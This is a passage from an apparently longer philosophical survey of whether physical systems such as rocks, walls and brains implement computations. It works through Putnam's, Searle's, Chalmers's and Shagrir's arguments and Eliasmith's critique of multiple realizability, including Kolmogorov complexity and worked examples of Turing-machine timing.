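Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that goes from A to B and from B back to A. (The parity checker does this if a signal arrives at every tick.) Over seven steps the automaton has to go through ABABABA. Chalmers sets out the argument that the rock does the same:

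1. Divide the seven minutes into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection *s*₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to *s*₇. Since the rock never repeats a state, no state belongs to two collections.
3. Define two new physical states with "or". The rock is in state *a* if it is in *s*₁ ∨ *s*₃ ∨ *s*₅ ∨ *s*₇, and in state *b* if it is in *s*₂ ∨ *s*₄ ∨ *s*₆.
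4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock now goes through ABABABA.
5. Show that each state causes the next. Suppose a being who knows all of physics learns that the rock is in state *a*, and also learns the conditions at its surface. State *a* covers four minutes' worth of total states, but because fields are continuous, only one of them fits those surface conditions. From that total state and the later conditions at the surface, the being can work out that the rock will enter *b*.

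The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. Here is the rock running a second one, which cycles through three states, at the same time as the first:

| Minute beginning | Rock | First automaton | Second automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | *s*₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | *s*₃ | A | C |
| 12:03 | *s*₄ | B | A |
| 12:04 | *s*₅ | A | B |
| 12:05 | *s*₆ | B | C |
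| 12:06 | *s*₇ | A | A |

Putnam admitted that a rock can't run an automaton that answers questions, because it has no way to take in a question or give an answer. But he argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs runs every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that print zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other tests whether the number is prime before printing. By Putnam's argument, the simpler machine also runs the prime-testing program. Functionalists had insisted that what happens between input and output matters. Putnam concluded that if they were right about the mind, behaviorism would be right too.

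### Hinckfuss's pail and Searle's wall

Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, credits the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss with an early version of the argument, from the 1970s. Hinckfuss's example was a bucket of water sitting in the sun, which could share a person's functional organization if the water's states were grouped suitably. The bucket is a more vivid example than Putnam's rock because so much happens in warm water, but Putnam's proof requires only that the object never repeat a state.

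Searle argued that the usual definition of computation made it unavoidable that his wall was running WordStar, though he didn't offer a proof that it was. He repeated the argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A carburetor can be made of brass or steel, but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer only has to have states that someone can label 0 and 1. On that definition, Searle wrote, the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are all digital computers.

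Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that being a 0 or a 1, unlike mass, isn't a physical feature of anything. Someone has to treat a voltage as a 1, just as someone has to use an object as a chair. He had once thought the computational theory of the brain was false, but now doubted that it could be "an empirical thesis at all".

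The objection about chairs is less of a problem for testing than Searle suggests. He allowed that scientists might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of the text editor vi. If so, they might also look for the pattern and not find it, and a psychologist who had predicted it would be wrong whether or not the pattern counts as a computation.

### Fitting a mapping to a recording

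The psychologist in the earlier example thinks that certain neurons run the parity checker, with fast firing for Odd. After three tones the neurons should be firing fast, but they are firing slowly, so the prediction has failed. Using Putnam's method, the psychologist could go back to the recording, group the brain's total states minute by minute, and construct a mapping on which the neurons did run the parity checker. A rival could use the same recording to show that they ran something else. Every theory that gets the person's answers right would be true of the brain, so no recording could count against any of them.

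But such a mapping can't be used to predict anything. State *a* contains only states that the rock was in before 12:07. At 12:08 the rock is in a new state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*, and the mapping doesn't specify whether it counts as A or B. To extend the mapping in advance, someone would have to know the rock's future in complete detail, and they would then learn nothing from the automaton.

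So a psychologist who names the mapping beforehand can still be wrong, even if Putnam's theorem is true. Many philosophers also wanted "this brain runs *T*" to be an ordinary factual claim that could be false under every mapping. That required a definition of implementation that rocks don't meet.

### Would the rock have done otherwise?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several definitions using another rock, which warms in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from *T* to *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. If we map these temperatures to 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock has gone through the same states as a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) with its output fed back into it.

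On the simple mapping account, that is enough for the rock to implement the NOT gate. On a counterfactual account it isn't, because a rock at temperature *T* in the evening would cool down. On a causal account, the rock's earlier states must cause its later ones, but here the sun causes the warming. A dispositional account excludes the rock because the rock has no tendency of its own to get warmer.

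Chalmers made a similar complaint about the fifth step of Putnam's proof. There, the all-knowing being can work out the rock's next state because Putnam lets it use information about what will reach the rock's surface during the next minute. But if the surroundings had been slightly different, the rock might have gone from *a* to some state other than *b*, so the transition isn't reliable.

His other objection was that Putnam ignored the rows of the automaton's table that never come up in the run. Suppose the table also sends C to D and D to C. The rock never enters C, and nothing about the rock makes it true that if it had been in C, it would have gone to D. Putnam had reproduced only one run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace.

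Chalmers chose not to make the seemingly simpler objection that "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" isn't a natural physical state, because he knew of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then showed that a very simple system can satisfy his counterfactuals. It needs a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. It also needs a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. He thought most physical systems contain both. For instance, marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

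Write [*i*, *j*] for the state in which the clock is at *i* and the dial is at *j*. To implement the table in which A and B alternate and C and D alternate, use this mapping:

| Dial setting | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | D | C | D |

Suppose the dial is at 1, so the system goes through ABAB. If the system had been in C instead, it would have gone to D, because the dial would have been at 2 and the clock would have ticked as usual. The same method works for every automaton without inputs, given a dial with enough settings and a clock that doesn't run out. Putnam's conclusion therefore holds for any system with a clock and a dial, even if implementation requires counterfactuals.

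Chalmers thought this showed only that automata without inputs are a poor way to describe a mind. They can only go through a fixed sequence of states, like wind-up toys. An automaton with inputs must be able to move from the same state to different next states, depending on the input. The parity checker must go from Even to Odd if a signal arrives and stay in Even if it doesn't, but a clock advances the same way in either case.

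Chalmers also found that adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. If a system has a dial and records all its inputs, so that every possible history leaves it in a different state, it implements every automaton with the same input and output behavior.

Suppose a box contains a relay that lights a lamp after an odd number of signals, and a pen that marks a strip of paper whenever a signal arrives. One theorist says that the box flips between two states. Another says that it runs a ten-state counter, which counts from 0 to 9, starts again, and lights the lamp at odd numbers. We can map a strip with 0, 10 or 20 marks to the counter's state 0, a strip with 1, 11 or 21 marks to state 1, and so on. Every row of the counter's transition table is then true of the box, and so are the counterfactuals it implies, even though the lamp doesn't depend on the strip.

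Both theories are therefore true of the box. Chalmers wrote that, for the same reason, two people who behave alike would run the same automaton if each carried a video camera and a dial. He called this kind of result "quite counterintuitive".

### Why Chalmers required separate parts

His solution was the combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of components, like the digits of a number, and the table specifies how each component depends on the others. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the table requires, in every combination of their states.

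A two-digit binary counter shows why this is harder to fake. It goes from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. At each signal the right digit flips, and the left digit flips only if the right digit was 1. Suppose we try to imitate it with two strips of paper, one for each digit, which both gain a mark at every signal:

| Marks on the strip | Left strip counts as | Right strip counts as |
|---|---|---|
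| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The imitation works as long as both strips have the same number of marks, but the definition also covers other combinations. If the left strip has one mark and the right strip has two, the state counts as 00, so the next signal should produce 01. Instead the strips end up with two and three marks, which counts as 11. In a real counter the left digit would have stayed at 0 because the right digit was 0, but here the right strip has no effect on the left one.

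Chalmers found one loophole even in this definition. If every component records the entire history of every other component, no two histories can be confused, and a suitable mapping exists. But a system with three components then triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, and it would soon be larger than the known universe.

He still thought such a system shouldn't count, and suggested that each transition in the table should have one uniform mechanism behind it, but left the details for later. He also worried that requiring separate regions was too strict, since ordinary computers often move a stored value from one part of memory to another. But without some such requirement, the components could be arbitrary groupings of the whole system's states, and the strips would qualify again.

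On this definition, Searle's wall almost certainly isn't running WordStar, and the claim that a particular brain runs *T* can be false. The claim is still hard to refute if a psychologist says only that the brain runs *T* under some division into regions, because the psychologist can keep proposing new divisions, as Watkins's chemist can keep trying new solvents. If the psychologist specifies the regions, the claim can be tested by changing the activity in one of them and watching the others.

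Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, did not accept that counterfactuals matter. He defended a weaker version of Putnam's result, that every open system implements the trace of any automaton over a limited period. If feelings depend only on what a system actually does, as an argument by Tim Maudlin suggests, then the trace might be all that matters for consciousness. But finding a trace in a brain can't help test a theory if every trace can be found in every object.

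### Copeland's honest labels

In "What is Computation?" (1996), Jack Copeland suggested another way to exclude the wall, which Scheutz explains and criticizes in *Do Walls Compute After All?* (1998). Copeland first reconstructed Searle's claim as a theorem. One records what every register in a real computer contains at each step while it runs WordStar, then chooses a part of the wall to stand for each register and labels that part's successive states to match the recording. Under these labels, a description of a computer running WordStar is true of the wall.

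Copeland pointed out that all the computing took place in the other machine. He proposed that a labeling is honest only if nobody constructed it after the fact and it gives the right counterfactuals. He thought either condition alone excluded the wall.

The ban on labels chosen after the fact comes close to what Popper wanted from a testable theory. But Scheutz argued that a rule can be set in advance and still be useless. In his example, an object's surface receives the inputs. The surface's condition during a given interval counts as the next input symbol, whatever that condition is, and the interior's state afterwards counts as the state the table requires. This rule covers every possible sequence of inputs in advance. Scheutz thought it satisfied the counterfactual condition "vacuously". He also doubted that the condition was reasonable, since even a PC won't follow its program near a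 strong magnet.

That comparison isn't convincing, because a PC disturbed by a magnet otherwise responds to its keyboard, whereas nobody can send Scheutz's wall a signal at all. The wall's surface behaves the same way whether the next symbol is supposed to be "signal" or "no signal", and the rule changes only the label. His construction also fits inputs of any length into the same period by using shorter and shorter intervals, so a theory on which each step takes 50 milliseconds would exclude it. Scheutz himself concluded that philosophers needed a better theory of implementation, not that walls are computers.

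In 2001 he proposed one, which Shagrir summarizes. An investigator chooses an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, which already groups physical states into types. The system's causal structure under that grouping gives its "characteristic automaton". The system then implements only automata no more complex than this one.

The choice of grouping matters a great deal. Christopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can act as a universal Turing machine if the binary digits of its position serve as the tape. Shagrir objects that a functionalist has no right to choose the grouping. An engineer can use circuit theory because the device is supposed to be a useful circuit. But a functionalist who chooses terms that make brains complex and rocks simple, because only brains have minds, assumes what the theory was meant to explain.

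This is a good objection to using implementation to define the mind. It matters less to a psychologist testing a theory, who can specify neural firing rates in advance and then turn out to be wrong.

Engineers who want to compute with unusual materials have a related problem, since a material is no help if the person interpreting it has to do all the computing. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) looks for an algorithm that would identify the automaton that a given physical system "naturally" implements.

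### Do computers need meanings, or jobs?

On the semantic account, computation is the processing of representations, or in Fodor's slogan, "no computation without representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a further restriction on mappings, because only physical states that represent something can count as computational states. The states Putnam's rock passes through from minute to minute don't represent anything, so they don't qualify.

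Which systems this account excludes depends on what it takes to represent something. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, the temperature of Hinckfuss's pail may represent how long the sun has been shining. But if a state represents only what someone uses it to represent, we have to ask who uses the states of the brain. Searle asked who reads the three-dimensional description of the scene that the visual system produces in Marr's theory.

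A functionalist who hopes to explain meaning in terms of computation can't use the semantic account, since it explains computation in terms of meaning. But an experimenter who has separate evidence of what a state represents can still use it. The psychologist, for example, could check whether the neurons fire fast after an odd number of flashes as well as an odd number of tones.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account defines a computer as a mechanism whose parts have functions and which manipulates states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. The states don't have to represent anything. Because its parts have functions, a computer can malfunction, as a parity checker does when one of its contacts sticks. A rock apparently can't malfunction, because its parts have no functions.

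The mechanistic account also answers part of Searle's objection about labels. We can call the relay's left side "Even" or "0", but we have to group all the positions on the left together because the lamp circuit responds to them in the same way. To find out what a box computes, an investigator therefore has to open it and see which differences in one part affect the others. In the box with the paper strip, the number of marks doesn't affect the lamp, so the strip has no part in lighting it.

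### Two programs in one circuit

Rocks don't meet the stricter definitions, but Shagrir argues that a suitably built machine could meet them for two different computations at once. He describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (over 5). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

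What the gate computes depends on where we draw the line between 0 and 1:

| Inputs | Output | If 1 means over 5 volts | If 1 means over 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If the line between 0 and 1 is drawn at 5 volts, this is an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the line is drawn at 2.5 volts, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Neither mapping uses odd collections of states, and both support counterfactuals.

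Shagrir also describes a gate that is an AND gate under both mappings. Alternating the two types of gate gives AND, AND, AND, AND under one mapping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other. He argues that an engineer could choose from a range of such gates to build a machine that runs one very complex automaton and also runs another with just as many gates. If running the right automaton were enough for a mind, the machine might have two minds. Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could have more than one mind.

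Piccinini's approach might settle which automaton the machine runs by looking at what the machine is connected to. Suppose the output moves a robot's arm whenever it exceeds 2.5 volts, which seems to favor OR. Shagrir replies that the arm might move a little at 2.5 volts and a lot at 5. If we then counted only the large movements as 1, the machine would be computing AND again. If we insist on one physical definition of movement, we tie the computation to particular hardware, and a robot with metal arms might never run the same program as a person.

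Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that the problem comes from physics. In statistical mechanics, a system's microstate is its exact condition at one moment. Physicists group microstates that share some feature, such as volume or the distribution of energy among the particles, and every microstate belongs to endlessly many such groups. To describe a system as computing, we must label one group 1 and another 0, and physics doesn't determine which groups to choose.

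They distinguish Putnam's theorem from a weaker one, which they call the multiple-computations theorem: systems complex enough to compute run more than one computation at the same time, even on the stricter definitions. They regard this as uncontroversial, and examples like Shagrir's support it. Researchers have proved something closer to Putnam's original result for artificial neural networks, provided the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

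Hemmo and Shenker also deny that a system's surroundings can pick out one computation. If the arm settles what the gate computes, something else has to settle which of the arm's states count as moving, and so on without end. Their own solution is to identify each kind of mental state with a physical kind. On their view, we notice some groups of microstates and not others because we are physical systems that respond to those groups. They accept that mental states therefore aren't multiply realizable.

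That is a lot to accept, and a psychologist can run an experiment without accepting it. The regress is a problem for someone who wants physics alone to determine which computation is the mind. A psychologist can stipulate that an output over 5 volts counts as a 1 and predict what the gate will do. The modest theorem means that a successful test doesn't show that *T* is the only program the brain runs, but *T* can still fail the test. For instance, a gate whose output is high when both inputs are low is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate under these two mappings.

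### Letting rocks compute

Most of these replies try to show that rocks don't run complicated programs. Schweizer, in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, grants that they do. But a rock that runs the right program has a mind only if running that program is enough to have one, a premise that Chalmers calls computational sufficiency and that is a form of the universality assumption. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account, with no limits on mappings, but rejects computational sufficiency as unnecessary for science. A computational theory can explain how people do what they do without implying that everything that runs the same program can do it.

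On this view, a theory is informative because of what it explains. A theory of human memory has to account for what people remember, how quickly they recall it and what they forget. The rock has no memory to explain, so it doesn't matter that some mapping relates the rock to the same program.

This solution probably requires working psychologists to give up the least, since they were only trying to explain people. But it doesn't settle which mapping to use for the brain. If any mapping will do, then "the brain runs *T*" is true but uninformative, and the useful part of the theory is the claim that particular neurons do particular things. Schweizer's solution therefore works only for theories that include claims about the hardware, and doesn't help theorists who want to say that a mind could exist in any material.

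### Computation without an observer

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) try to save a version of that stronger view with a theory of what computation would have to be like to matter for consciousness. They accept that labels are up to the observer, so the same voltage recording could be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices. But they argue that a system's causal organization isn't up to the observer, and they propose two conditions for a computational property to be a candidate for mattering to consciousness.

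First, it must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without changing their behavior, just as a triangle keeps its angles when someone renames the axes. Second, it must depend on an organization in which several variables affect one another, and this must show up when an experimenter intervenes on them.

They illustrate the second condition with a type of neural network that settles into one of several stored patterns. If an experimenter changes one node slightly, the network may correct the change, but a change that takes it past a certain boundary sends it to a different pattern. A lookup table could store the network's answer to every input, but interfering with the table partway through wouldn't produce the same corrections and switches.

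The conditions exclude the earlier problem cases, because the dial doesn't affect the clock and the paper strip doesn't affect the relay. The conditions would also exclude the relay itself if we described it with only one variable, but Ma and Kanai are describing what could matter for consciousness, not what it takes to compute.

Shagrir's gate is a harder test, because moving the line from 5 volts to 2.5 puts middle voltages in a different group instead of just renaming the groups. Ma and Kanai call such a grouping a partition, and concede that the system doesn't determine which partition to use. They argue that a partition, unlike a label, can be wrong, because it leads to predictions about what interventions will do. For the gate, however, both partitions lead to correct predictions. Whatever voltages an experimenter applies to the inputs, the AND table correctly predicts which outputs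 exceed 5 volts, and the OR table correctly predicts which exceed 2.5.

Ma and Kanai also say that once the partition is in place, the system's own dynamics can determine the right level of detail. One measure they mention is effective information. To calculate it for the gate, set every combination of inputs equally often and work out how much the output reveals about the inputs, in bits:

| Description of the gate | Input combinations | Effective information |
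|---|---|---|
| AND (line at 5 volts) | 4 | 0.81 bits |
| OR (line at 2.5 volts) | 4 | 0.81 bits |
| Low, middle and high | 9 | 0.99 bits |

AND and OR tie on the measure, and the description with three levels does better than both. If we accept that result, the gate is really a three-valued device, and a brain made of such gates wouldn't implement a theory written in terms of AND or OR, however well the theory predicted its behavior. Shagrir considered a similar rule, that only a system's most detailed automaton counts, and called it ad hoc. Under that rule, people would no longer count as having minds if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

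The result also depends on the choice of measure. An output with two possible values can reveal at most 1 bit, and one with three can reveal about 1.58. If we divide each figure by its maximum, AND and OR each score 81 percent and the three-level description scores only 62 percent, so AND and OR rank higher but are still tied with each other. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that the choice of measure depends on a theory of what consciousness is.

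Ma and Kanai's proposal therefore handles rocks and walls but leaves the multiple-computations problem largely unsolved. An investigator still has to decide which physical differences count, and a theorist can still avoid refutation by revising that decision after each failed experiment. Ma and Kanai are right that a partition can be wrong, but only if someone commits to it before the experiment.

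## Eliasmith's case that multiple realizability cannot be tested (2002)

Most philosophers who answered Searle tried to show that walls don't run word processors. Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, thought functionalists would still face a problem even if this were settled. In *The Myth of the Turing Machine* he argued that the usual notion of equivalent computations can't help anyone establish that a machine is running a word processor, even when it is. He concluded that claims of multiple realizability are "untestable and uninformative".

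### The seven steps

Eliasmith thought that functionalists typically reason like this:

1. Anything that has a mind is a cognitive system.
2. Every cognitive system is a computational system.
3. For any computational system, some Turing machine describes it completely.
4. So for any cognitive system, some Turing machine describes it completely.
5. Defining a Turing machine doesn't require specifying any hardware.
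6. So we can define cognitive systems without specifying any hardware.
7. So we can define systems with minds without specifying any hardware.

He objected that the argument is invalid because the phrase "computational system" changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2 it refers to a thing that computes, such as a brain or a laptop. In step 3 it has to refer to a set of computations, because that is all a Turing machine describes completely. Nobody could work out from a machine table how much a laptop weighs or when its battery will die.

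Functionalists could reply that a Turing machine leaves out the weight and the battery but captures everything that matters to thinking. Eliasmith anticipated this reply and agreed that it would rescue the argument if it were true. But it is a large extra premise, as a comparison with digestion shows. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, accepts that digestion runs some computation, as every physical process does. Replacing "cognitive" with "digestive" in steps 2 to 6 would therefore seem to prove that digestion doesn't depend on chemistry, which is false, since a machine could run the same computation without breaking down any food. Chalmers answers that a mind thinks in virtue of running a computation, whereas a stomach doesn't digest in virtue of running one. Functionalists need that claim, and Turing's work doesn't establish it.

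### Athlon Alan and Intel Alan

Eliasmith attacked the extra premise with an example about speed. Two machines have to tell friends from foes. Athlon Alan does it in less than a second. Intel Alan computes the same function, and so gives the same answers, but it takes nearly ten minutes because its architecture and basic operations are badly suited to the task. It may therefore fail to recognize an approaching foe in time.

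Eliasmith concluded that what matters to cognition is computational complexity, which he defined as roughly the number of steps a computation takes. He cited the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who he said had proved that two implementations can't usefully count as equivalent "unless they are almost identical". One machine needs an emulator to run another's algorithm, and the emulator adds work that we can ignore only for infinitely long strings of symbols.

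### What Kolmogorov proved

Kolmogorov's theorem is about the length of programs, not the number of steps they take. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

The shortest program's length depends on the programming language, which might seem to make the measure arbitrary. The invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, shows that the choice makes only a limited difference. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*:

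|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*

Here *K*ᵤ(*x*) and *K*ᵥ(*x*) are the lengths of the shortest programs that print *x* on the two machines.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof of the main step. They number all the possible programming languages and build a universal machine that reads a row of *e* zeros, a 1 and a program *p*, then runs *p* in language number *e*. If *p* is the shortest program for *x* in that language, the universal machine can print *x* from a program only *e* + 1 symbols longer, and this extra length is the same for every *x*. In practice the extra part would be an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in another language. If the interpreter is 2,000 bits long, a program of 1,000,000 bits grows to 1,002,000.

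So the theorem is nearly the opposite of what Eliasmith took it to be. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls the measure universal because every universal computer gives roughly the same result. Kolmogorov expected results from reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically the same on all of them.

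Eliasmith was right that the constant matters for short strings, since a 2,000-bit interpreter is far longer than a 50-bit string. Psychologists run into this problem. According to *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), they seldom estimate complexity with compression software because it doesn't work on strings of fewer than about 100 symbols, where the result depends too much on the choice of software.

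But even a large constant wouldn't explain why Intel Alan is slow. A program that adds by looking up every answer in a huge list is longer than one that counts up from zero, but it is also faster. Even if two machines used the same programming language, so that the constant was zero, one could still be 600 times slower than the other.

The mathematician Leonid Levin devised a variant that includes time by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. It wouldn't help Eliasmith much. If Intel Alan's program is as long as Athlon Alan's but needs 600 times as many steps, its score is only about 9 bits higher, because log₂ 600 is about 9.2.

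### A better theorem for the example

Computer scientists have another principle that fits the two Alans better, the extended Church–Turing thesis. Under this thesis, any reasonable machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a computation that takes *T* steps on one machine takes at most a constant times a fixed power of *T* on the other. Dershowitz (2012), in *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, proved a version for algorithms that take one definite step at a time and don't interact with anything while they run. *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (2019) quotes a stricter version, which also limits the increase in memory to a constant factor.

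A polynomial slowdown can matter a great deal to an animal, even though it doesn't change whether a problem counts as tractable. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives the example of a Turing machine, which can simulate *T* steps of a random-access machine in about *T*³ steps. If the random-access machine recognizes a foe in 1,000 steps, the Turing machine might need a billion. At a million steps per second, recognizing the foe would then take almost 17 minutes instead of a thousandth of a second.

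Whether the two Alans are equivalent therefore depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Are Athlon Alan and Intel Alan equivalent? |
|---|---|
| The answer to every input | yes |
| The length of the shortest programs, up to a constant | yes, if both are universal |
| The growth of the running time, up to a polynomial | yes, if both are reasonable machines |
| The steps between input and output | only if they use the same ones |
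| The answer and a one-second deadline | no |

The example is a good objection to the view that computing the same function guarantees the same mental abilities, but functionalists had mostly required more. Putnam's and Block's versions of functionalism depended on the states between input and output, and Pylyshyn required the same steps on the same functional architecture.

A functionalist can also write the deadline into the function, as Eliasmith explained in a note. Mathematicians define a function as a set of input-output pairs. Physical inputs and outputs also occur at particular times, so we can pair "this input at this time" with "this output at that time". Intel Alan then computes a different function from Athlon Alan. Eliasmith took this as evidence that nobody can separate function from implementation. But "answer correctly within a second" still leaves the material open, since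 neurons or silicon might manage it, though beer cans surely wouldn't.

### Water Alan, silicon Alan and Nala

Eliasmith's other examples are about finding out what an unfamiliar machine computes. They start from a Turing machine that adds, which he named Alan:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1, move right, go to 2 | leave 1, move right, stay in 1 |
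| 2 | leave 0, move left, go to 3 | leave 1, move right, stay in 2 |
| 3 | leave 0, move left, stay in 3 | write 0, move left, go to 4 |
| 4 | leave 0, move right, halt | leave 1, move left, stay in 4 |

To add 2 and 3, someone writes 110111 on the tape, with a 0 between the two numbers. The machine replaces the 0 with a 1, which makes six ones in a row. It then moves to the end of the row and erases the last 1, leaving five.

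Suppose one engineer builds Alan in silicon and another builds it from pipes carrying water. An investigator later finds both machines without knowing what they are. If the investigator starts by describing electrons and molecules, the two descriptions will be enormously complex and completely different, and the investigator may never find the four states the engineers had in mind. Eliasmith concluded that equivalence is too hard to establish, even between machines that share a table.

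Eliasmith thought it was also too easy. Nala is a machine that someone builds from a table chosen at random. It too has an enormous number of possible descriptions, so an investigator could probably find one that matches water Alan's. He thought a match between Nala and water Alan was just as likely as one between water Alan and silicon Alan.

Both problems arise because no engineer can build a system with only four states. Any physical system has other states, and therefore endless other tables. A functionalist might not mind this, as long as the right table is among them. Eliasmith replied that things without minds would probably have the right table too, so having it would not show that something has a mind. He added that nobody could test whether the table is enough for a mind, because nobody can build a system that has only that table.

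### How likely is an accidental match?

For a table as small as Alan's, Eliasmith's worry about Nala is reasonable. Each of the eight entries combines one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of five next steps (the four states and halting), so it has 20 possibilities. There are therefore 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible tables. The names of states 2, 3 and 4 can be arranged in six ways without changing what the machine does, so about one random table in 4 billion is equivalent to Alan's. If every new description of Nala gave a new random table, an investigator who tried several billion descriptions could expect to find an adder. Most descriptions wouldn't give a reliable table, so the search would take longer.

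A table for a mind would be far larger. Chalmers considers a computation with 1,000 parts, each of which can have ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each must reliably lead to the right next state. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet these conditions at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But someone determined to find a match would try many sets of states and choose the best, so this figure understates the chance of an accidental match. Testing the chosen description on sums that weren't used to choose it guards against this.

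If Nala passed that test too, it would be sensible to conclude that Nala adds, even though nobody intended it to, since octopuses can remember things without anyone having intended that. If the states that match Alan's play no part in anything else Nala does, they are of little interest. Egan (2012) makes a related point about Putnam's and Searle's examples. She argues that deviant implementations don't make computational explanation trivial, but that we can see why only by considering how a system uses the computation when it exercises a cognitive ability.

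### Timing the two adders

The investigator can also do better than starting with molecules. On Alan's table, adding *a* and *b* takes 2(*a* + *b*) + 4 steps. Suppose that every step takes two seconds in water and a millionth of a second in silicon:

| Sum | Steps | Water Alan | Silicon Alan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 8 | 16 seconds | 8 microseconds |
| 2 + 3 | 14 | 28 seconds | 14 microseconds |
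| 10 + 10 | 44 | 88 seconds | 44 microseconds |

Silicon Alan is two million times faster than the water machine, but the two machines' times grow in the same proportions. If the water machine took as long to add 1 + 1 as to add 10 + 10, it couldn't be running Alan's table in steps of equal duration. So the claim that these two machines run the same program is testable, even though they are made of different materials.

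Other tables might produce the same times, as Townsend found with serial and parallel processes, so the investigator should also interfere with the machines. Stopping either one during 2 + 3, just after it fills the gap, should leave six ones on the tape. A machine that adds in some other way would probably leave something else.

Neither test requires a machine that runs only one program. Chalmers mentions that the computer on his desk is running a text editor and a clock program at the same time, and he sees no problem with this as long as the computer isn't running everything.

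Eliasmith's point is stronger against the claim that running a program is enough for a mind. If a machine runs *T* and turns out to have a mind, one of its other properties might be responsible. Experimenters usually handle this by varying the other properties, which here would mean running *T* on very different hardware. But those machines would all give the same answers and differ only in things like speed and how they break down.

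### What a machine table leaves out

Miłkowski's *Beyond Formal Structure* (2011) discusses both of these differences. Turing's model and the other standard models of computation don't specify how many seconds a step takes. Since psychologists use reaction times to test theories about mental processes, Miłkowski thinks an account of implementation has to include more than these models do, which partly supports Eliasmith.

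Miłkowski's example of a breakdown is a Turing machine made of steel and rubber that changes T to F and F to T on a paper tape. Its head is so worn that it tears the paper. Nobody could predict the tearing from the machine's table, but an engineer could predict it from the blueprint. Breakdowns matter in cognitive science because researchers use the effects of brain injuries to judge which computations the brain runs.

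Eliasmith also imagines running an old version of WordPerfect on a Linux laptop that emulates an old Macintosh. A real Macintosh has no emulator that could fail, so an investigator could detect this kind of emulator by its characteristic failures, as well as by the time it takes.

Miłkowski rejects the argument that minds can't be computational because Turing machines have no time dimension. He attributes it to other critics, though Eliasmith came close to it when he wrote that descriptions of Turing machines are "dimensionless" and their implementations are not. Miłkowski thinks the argument confuses a model with the thing it represents. An ordinary map of Warsaw doesn't show the kiosks that sell apples, so you can't use it to explain why he keeps walking several hundred meters north of his apartment. You would need a more detailed map. Computer scientists can likewise add time to their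 models, as Nagy and Akl did in 2011.

Miłkowski proposes that a full description of a computing system should consist of an abstract specification of the computation and a blueprint of the mechanism that carries it out. Investigators must be able to identify the mechanism's parts independently of the computation they are supposed to perform. For water Alan, they would trace the pipes and valves before asking whether anything goes through four states. This makes equivalence easier to find, because there are far fewer valves than molecules. It also makes accidental matches rarer, because an arbitrary collection of Nala's molecules isn't a part of any mechanism.

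On this approach, multiple realizability becomes the testable claim that two systems share a specification but have different blueprints. This works only if the specification and the blueprint are kept separate. If running the same computation required the same blueprint, water Alan and silicon Alan could never run the same computation, and multiple realizability would be false by definition.

### Limits on time and resources

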